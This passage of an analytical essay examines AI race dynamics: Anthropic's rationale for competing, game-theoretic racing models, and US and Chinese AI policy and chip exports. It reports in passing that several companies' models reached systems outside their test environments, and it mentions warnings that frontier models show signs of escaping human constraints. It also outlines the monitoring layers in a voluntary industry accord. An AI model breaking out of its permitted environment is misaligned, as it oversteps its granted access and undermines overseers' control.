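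*Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentary on the company's business, objects that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the companies may all have been responding to the same pressure from regulators. The dates give some support to each side. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when no law required one. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments they would produce such documents. The companies probably got the template from Anthropic, but much of the pressure to use it came from governments. The bioweapons filters are better evidence of a change in behaviour than the frameworks, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate customers.

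Anthropic also concedes that part of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high.

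Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Williams and Freund now view the new policy more favourably than they did at first, partly because it requires regular reports on risk, but they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

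### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed this kind of competition a decade before these policies existed. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

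A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the added risk of disaster if it wins, which is ε/*n*, because each of the *n* teams is equally likely to win. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

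s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with μ = 1, meaning the largest possible skill gap between two teams equals the advantage a team would gain by abandoning every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
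|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These chances of disaster are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Halving enmity reduces the danger a great deal with two teams, but much less with five. Information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks.

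The model partly supports the wish to stay in front. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, and 0.5 if enmity is 0.4. A bigger lead therefore allows more care. But every team in the model would choose the same safety level in the same position, so it doesn't matter which team leads. A new company founded to be careful also raises the number of teams (*n*), which usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

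Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust and encouraging them to merge. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in late 2023, they briefly considered merging with Anthropic and spoke to Amodei about leading the combined company. Daily Sabah reports that the news infuriated many OpenAI employees. Enmity between the companies made the merger unacceptable, and Altman was back within days.

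### A game between two developers

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how distrust alone can start a race. Two developers each choose to be careful or to go fast. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 5% of the time, and a fast winner 20%. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each developer values a catastrophe at 0 and its own safe win at 100, but discounts its rival's safe win by a fraction *e*, to 100(1 − *e*).

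If A goes fast and B is careful, A wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8, which is worth 64 to A. B wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95, which is worth 19(1 − *e*) to A. A's expected payoff is therefore 83 − 19*e*. The other payoffs follow the same way, and B's mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to A | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
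| Careful | Careful | 5% | 95 − 47.5e | 90.3 | 80.8 | 66.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 17% | 83 − 19e | 81.1 | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| Careful | Fast | 17% | 83 − 64e | 76.6 | 63.8 | 44.6 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 80 − 40e | 76.0 | 68.0 | 56.0 |

Against a fast rival, being careful is better if 83 − 64*e* is more than 80 − 40*e*, which means *e* must be below 0.125. Against a careful rival, it is better if 95 − 47.5*e* is more than 83 − 19*e*, which means *e* must be below about 0.42. The level of enmity therefore decides what kind of game the developers are in:

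- Below 0.125, each developer should be careful whatever the other does.
- Between 0.125 and 0.42, each should do what it expects the other to do.
- Above 0.42, each should go fast whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

Two organisations that both want AI to go well can quadruple the risk of catastrophe because each would much prefer to be in charge. Neither developer in this game wants money, and they don't have to hate each other, since a developer with an enmity of 0.42 still values its rival's safe success at 58 out of 100.

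Doubts about a rival's values raise the enmity *e*, while doubts about its conduct lower a developer's estimate of the chance that the rival will be careful, which matters in the middle range. At an enmity of 0.2, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 22% chance that its rival will be. At 0.3 the required chance is 55%, and at 0.4 it is 92%. An audit that showed each company what the other was doing could therefore stop a race in the middle range, but above 0.42 the companies would need something that changed the payoffs, such as a law with penalties.

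In its current policy, Anthropic makes promises that suit the middle range. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it does. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed to make such a case itself, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. But by requiring strong evidence about every competitor, Anthropic behaves like a player near the top of the middle range, because one uncooperative or secretive rival would release it from the promise to match the others.

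### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The game above becomes a prisoner's dilemma when enmity exceeds 0.42, and the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing have the same structure. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race.

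The two readings lead to different policies. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is worthless without enforcement, and a country that expects its rival to cheat should cheat too. If it is a trust dilemma, both countries can keep an agreement out of self-interest, as long as each can see that the other is keeping it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant what the security argument assumes, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states act rationally to survive, but argue that racing would then be disastrous:

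- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded.
- Only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and rapid progress is when developers are most likely to lose control.
- Whoever controlled the winning system could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to inspect, because it would need enormous data centres and, until it succeeded, the rest of the economy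 would not depend on it. They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

The payoffs assume much of what is in dispute, since a state that thought it could control superintelligence would value winning alone at far more than 2. Katzke and Futerman give an example of such a state. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% could change its mind.

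They also suggest that two states could trust each other once each had shown it was rational. This is too optimistic, because a rational state that expects its rival to race will race too. Each state also has to know whether the other expects it to race.

In the two-developer game, whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how dangerous it is to go fast. If going fast caused a catastrophe 50% of the time instead of 20%, being careful would be the best response to a careful rival at any level of enmity up to 1, and the dilemma would disappear. If going fast raised the risk only to 10%, the dilemma would begin at an enmity of 0.14. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a trust dilemma may therefore agree about how states behave but disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

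*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model that allows both readings. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they fear catastrophe less than a rival's victory, they race, especially if they are nearly level. As they come to see losing control as worse, the game can become one of trust, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Eventually each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive.

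Roussel and colleagues also find a case that the symmetrical game leaves out. A state that is well ahead may pause because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees the pause as a chance to overtake. Anthropic says it fears the same would happen if a careful developer stopped alone. That gives a leader good reason to want binding rules on everyone, but in early 2026 Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was lobbying for such rules less actively than its own reasoning required.

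### Whether the argument proves too much

Any founder can use the participation argument, since nobody starts a company believing that someone else would be safer. If the leaders of four companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. A leader's confidence is therefore poor evidence that their company is the most careful, even to that leader. Supporters can fairly reply that an argument isn't false just because some people misuse it. As Amodei says, the risk depends on the choices of whoever builds AI, including how they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But then outsiders who can inspect the companies and have no stake in the answer should judge who is careful.

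The argument is also hard to prove wrong. Its supporters can say the strategy is working if rivals copy Anthropic's practices, and that the world has even greater need of a careful developer if they don't. Nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic, so it is hard to test Amodei's belief that the company's record validates the strategy. In its defence, the company did name hopes that had failed in its February review, which people with an unfalsifiable belief seldom do.

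A clear stopping condition would make the argument easier to test. The original policy came close to providing one, but Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and that a later version widened this exception. They add that the company had a reason not to acknowledge that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot learn from either statement what evidence would be enough.

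The strongest objection is that careful developers bring about the competition they fear. Anthropic trained its first chatbot in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, giving up a chance to be first. Rumours about the project still reached Altman in mid-November, and he told his staff to release a rival product as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to Daily Sabah.

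It is less clear how much this hurried OpenAI. OpenAI already had similar projects and had considered a launch in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought ChatGPT forward by only about four months. But ChatGPT's success drew money and rivals into the field, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed each other ever since. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's progress with them. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia (2026) likewise blames the split between the companies for a race-like dynamic around ever more powerful models.

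In the two-developer game, a newcomer can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the first developer would have done alone. A developer with no rival would be careful, because that gives it a 95% chance of a safe win, compared with 80% if it goes fast, and the risk would be 5%. If a second developer enters and enmity is above 0.42, both go fast and the risk rises to 20%. But if the first developer is reckless and would go fast even without a rival, a newcomer that stays careful lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. The improvement is small because the careful developer usually loses. If it had enough talent and money to win 80% of the time without cutting corners, the risk would fall to 8%, and if it persuaded its rival to be careful too, the risk would fall to 5%.

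These figures are the strongest argument for Anthropic's strategy, and they also show how much it has to achieve. To do much good, a careful developer has to either win without going fast or change how its rivals behave.

Supporters also answer that the rivals exist anyway, which is now true. This defence was weaker when OpenAI set out to challenge Google in 2015, because there were far fewer serious competitors and OpenAI helped create the race. A company that leaves today can't undo the damage from its founding, so the decision should depend on whether the others would slow down without it. With several American and several Chinese companies still competing, they probably wouldn't slow down much. That is a reason for a careful company to stay in the field, but it doesn't show that the company has to lead it.

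## What the United States and China say and do

Whether two countries can both hold back from a race depends on what each believes the other wants. Official strategies take about as little effort to write as company essays, so licences, budgets and export rules are a better guide to what officials care about.

### American plans

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the memorandum's aims as leading safe AI development, using AI for national security and building global governance.

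A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, went much further. It recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI. It wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. According to Guancha's summary of the *Guardian* article, Aschenbrenner had called for the same thing in an essay a few months earlier. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a project. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. The companies that would have received the contracts had an obvious interest in the proposal, though Helberg's job doesn't discredit it.

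This remains the clearest call by an official American body to pursue AGI as such, and nothing on that scale has followed. In its defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is meant for scientific research, although his order describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to the federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it brings 15 agencies together with companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI on scientific problems.

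The Trump administration dropped Biden's emphasis on safety. It revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", in a speech that Abiri quotes. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, begins by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It covers innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises the three orders Trump signed with the plan, which required agencies to buy only politically neutral language models, sped up permits for data centres and set up a programme to export American AI.

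The plan does not set a goal of building AGI. It says the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will gain economic and military benefits. The size of that ecosystem depends on how many people and governments use its chips, models and standards. A country can win that contest without building a system that outperforms people at most work, and could lose it even if it built one first.

The administration's plan does include safety measures. It proposed research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But it justified the research on control partly by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. That is a good reason to fund the research, but someone with no other reason would stop funding it once the systems were reliable enough for the armed forces.

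### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

By mid-2026, the administration had become more interested in oversight because AI models could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June, in an order on cybersecurity and advanced AI, Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration wanted to see dangerous models early, but it cut the proposed warning time by two thirds to get an order that companies liked better.

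On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That week he also rejected appeals to slow AI development, arguing that whoever wins the AI race wins, according to Guancha.

Two weeks later, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new term covers all AI, including the software in a school competition advertised on the federal website, so official statements are easy to misread. The same website now declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, which sounds like a decision to build something far beyond human ability. It describes what the winner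 gets in nearly the same words as the Action Plan, with "security rewards" in place of military benefits.

On the same day, 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman and Huang signed for their companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

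- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This is a serious list, and its mention of alignment is notable because Trump had dismissed the danger two weeks earlier. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments,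 so for them the accord partly describes repairs they already needed to make.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. His appointment suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a security matter, though it is weak evidence of what the task force will do. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

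These remarks are more consistent than they seem. In all of them, Trump accepts precautions that companies choose for themselves and rejects any that might make America lose its lead. His tone changed a great deal between September and November, but the policy changed only from no commitments to voluntary ones. Backing one of the bills before Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model would be much better evidence that he had changed his mind about the risk.

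### The incident hotline

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Amodei applauded the hotline.

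The two governments described the agreement differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American statement beside the Chinese government's, which calls the technology AI throughout. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also calls it AI. Because the two accounts differ even on something as minor as the name, one government's summary is poor evidence of what both have promised.

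Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 11 November that he also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). He also said they had discussed superintelligence, though given how he uses the term, he may just have meant AI.

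Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more decisions but is vaguer, since a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute would still count as "involved". It also fits poorly with the Pentagon's refusal to assure Anthropic that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons.

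A hotline is useful for accidents that could be mistaken for attacks. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. A hotline would do much less to solve the trust dilemma, because each government would need to know how much computing power the other was using and for what. Neither has offered to disclose this.

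### Chinese plans

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread the technology through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The council wants more than 70% of the country to be using the latest generation of AI devices and agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and China to be an "intelligent society" by 2035. None of these adoption targets depends on having the world's best model.

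The Communist Party took the same approach in its recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It told officials to carry out AI Plus across the economy and to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and a few other technologies. This last goal is about security, because American export controls had shown how much China depended on foreign suppliers.

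Chinese leaders have occasionally mentioned AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. Two years later, Xi told a Politburo study session that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

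Prestige is more prominent in China's foreign policy on AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It presents AI as a public good that countries should share and promises help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. Beijing presumably welcomed the contrast with Washington's talk of dominance. The offer to share AI also suits a country whose companies are slightly behind and win users by giving their models away. The state newspaper Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, citing that site's spring report.

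The table compares how much weight each government gives to four kinds of reason.

| Document | Growth | Security | Prestige | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Little | The main reason | American leadership in AGI | Absent |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Central | Central | "Global dominance" | A few research and testing proposals |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Little | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Little | The main subject, but voluntary |
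| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Development, especially in poorer countries | Little | China as a provider of rules and technology | A major theme, in general terms |
| China's AI Plus guidelines, August 2025 | The main reason | Little | Some | A short passage on errors, bias and opaque models |
| Party recommendations for the five-year plan, October 2025 | The main reason | Self-reliance in chips | Leading in industrial use | New laws and ethical rules |

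### Whether Beijing fears losing control

Chinese law is stricter than American law on the release of AI products. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and pass a security assessment. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so it shows that the state will accept slower releases to control what people read, but it is much weaker evidence of whether officials would accept delay to prevent a catastrophe.

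This second concern appears to be growing. A framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles. At the Washington summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On 3 November 2026, the government's economic planning agency said that China would speed up legislation on AI and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement is still only a promise to legislate, but it marks a change of direction, because the State Council had listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it.

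That same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't binding, but officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership considers acceptable to say, and Chinese developers will now find it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as an American problem.

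The Chinese Communist Party may well be concerned about AI because it fears anything it doesn't control and wants to protect its own power. This motive hardly matters for avoiding extinction, because a government that wants to stay in charge has a strong reason to prevent AI from taking over. But the same motive gives the party no reason to object to AI that helps it watch its citizens, which is the danger Anthropic stresses.

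China's government also distrusts American warnings. In September 2026, when a reporter asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Analysts told Global Times that American talk of safety was a way to lock in a commercial lead. Amodei's demand that America keep its lead lends their view some support. Beijing can agree that the danger is real and still refuse a deal it thinks would make its disadvantage permanent.

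### Selling chips to China

The US government's decisions about whether to let Nvidia sell chips to China are the best test of how it weighs security against money, because every sale brings revenue to an American company and gives China more computing power.

| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia responds with weaker chips for China, eventually including the H20 |
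| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop, and Nvidia takes a charge of about $4.5 billion |
| July and August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 again | The government is to receive 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 | Approved customers only, with 25% for the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues rules for the H200 | Case-by-case review, testing in the United States, no military use, and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers |
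| November 2026 | The administration announces further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips | It does so on 16 November, three days before Trump meets Xi |

The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, by the measure used in American export rules. In eight months, the administration went from blocking the H20 to allowing the H200. About a week after Nvidia said that H20 sales would resume, the administration had written in the Action Plan that "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" was a matter of national security.

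Concern for security can't explain the 25% fee, because a chip that is harmless in Chinese hands needs no restriction on security grounds, and a payment doesn't make a dangerous chip safer. Along with the fee, the administration adopted a cap and a ban on military customers, which it would have had no reason to do if it cared only about money. It was therefore evidently prepared to trade some security for revenue.

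Some officials saw no trade-off in selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". On this view, selling chips weakens Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and keeps China dependent. The Chinese government seems to have taken the argument seriously. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers held up shipments of another Nvidia chip, the H200, before the government approved some purchases.

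But the argument works only over the several years in which China builds or fails to build its own chip industry. If advanced AI is as close as Anthropic and OpenAI say, computing power delivered in 2026 matters more than market share in 2035. Lutnick's position makes sense for someone who expects AI to remain an important industry for decades, but much less for someone who thinks a lead of a few months could decide the fate of the world. This suggests that the administration did not really believe the strongest version of the security argument.

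Chips were also a bargaining tool. Lutnick tied the return of the H20 to a deal on rare earths, the metals that China refines and American manufacturers need. The November restrictions are consistent with bargaining, but also with a real concern about security. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

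### What Chinese developers say they want

Chinese companies talk about AGI far more openly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He said that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also said that China could not keep following others forever and had to start contributing original technology. He argued that publishing DeepSeek's models attracts talented people and earns respect. His stated reasons combine curiosity and national pride, and he said little about profit or military power. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, which paid for its research, so he could ignore investors more easily than most founders can.

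Zhipu and MiniMax, two other leading developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both tell investors they are working towards AGI. Zhipu describes its mission as teaching machines to think like humans, and MiniMax uses the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone". Both need investors to believe in the goal. Zhipu, for example, had a net loss of 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, from products such as companion chatbots and video generators, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers are mainly an arm of the state.

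Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, has also told interviewers that he is pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

These leaders say less about extinction than Amodei or Altman do, but some Chinese developers talk about danger. Zhipu joined the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because of job losses. Job loss is a more common worry in China than an AI takeover, and AI Plus could add to that worry.

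### Britain and the European Union

Britain has moved its AI policy from safety towards growth and security. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a government institute to test frontier models. In January 2025 the government accepted a plan with 50 recommendations for economic growth, and a month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Like the United States, it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, which China signed. Because Google owns DeepMind, Britain has no developer of its own to rival OpenAI, so its influence on catastrophic risk comes mostly from the institute's tests, which have continued under the new name.

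In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, the European Union says it wants to be "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". It proposed to raise €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres. Unlike the United States, it also has binding rules for the most capable models. Under the AI Act, their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the law lists loss of control as one of these risks. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, partly out of concern for competitiveness. So the fear of falling behind affects regulators even in places that are unlikely to win the race.

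### AGI, or the wide use of AI

A government that was pursuing AGI above all else would probably pool its companies' computing power in one project, pay for it, hoard chips and keep its best models secret. Neither the United States nor China is known to have done this. The United States leaves the work to competing companies and has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. China discourages purchases of the chips its developers most want and lets those developers publish their models. Its national AI investment fund, set up in early 2025, has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Chinese state banks and local governments provide much more, but much of that money goes to chips, factories and applications.

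Some of this evidence has other explanations. A country that is behind gains from open models because they undercut the leader's prices, and it might stop releasing its models openly if it got ahead. Beijing could be resisting Nvidia as part of a long-term plan to win the race. It has also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which shows that it regards their knowledge as strategic. Either country could have secret projects, although the data centres they would need are hard to hide.

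On balance, the public record suggests that both governments want their countries to use AI widely, profit from it and avoid depending on the other country. AGI itself is the goal of companies in both countries, and of one American commission whose advice Congress did not take. If this is right, people who cite a Chinese state project to build AGI as a reason to hurry are overestimating how much a modest American delay would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

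Treating AI as an industry is less reassuring about the danger of losing control. Fast permits for data centres, export programmes and subsidies for adoption bring money and computing power to the companies trying to build AGI. Trump's government has put no binding limit on how capable their models can become, and China's has so far only promised standards. Officials who think of AI as an industry may also be slow to notice when a company is close to something more dangerous, because sales, exports and adoption rates would look healthy.

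## Positions on regulation before different audiences

American officials learn much of what they know about AI from the companies they would have to regulate. Any company adapts its arguments to its audience, so a change in what it asks for is better evidence of its motives than a change in wording, especially when the new request would burden it less.

### The Senate in 2023

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Amodei told the same subcommittee in July that AI might help many more people build biological weapons within two to three years. He asked for a testing and auditing regime for new models, more money for the government's standards institute, and a secure supply of chips. Both men gave safety as their main reason and asked for rules that would bind their own companies.

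In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped the testimony from the subcommittee's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies build it in line with American values. Senators often repeated these ideas with fewer reservations. For example, Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but said that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

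Leach concludes that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, but senators may also have influenced the industry. In one example, Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker made his at the first hearing, and the Nvidia scientist did not testify until the third.

Leach doesn't count how often each theme appears, so the study can't show whether companies argue differently elsewhere. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores texts by how much they emphasise national security, safety, industrial policy, antitrust and civil rights. They designed it for policy proposals, but it could also score company statements.

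### The White House in 2025

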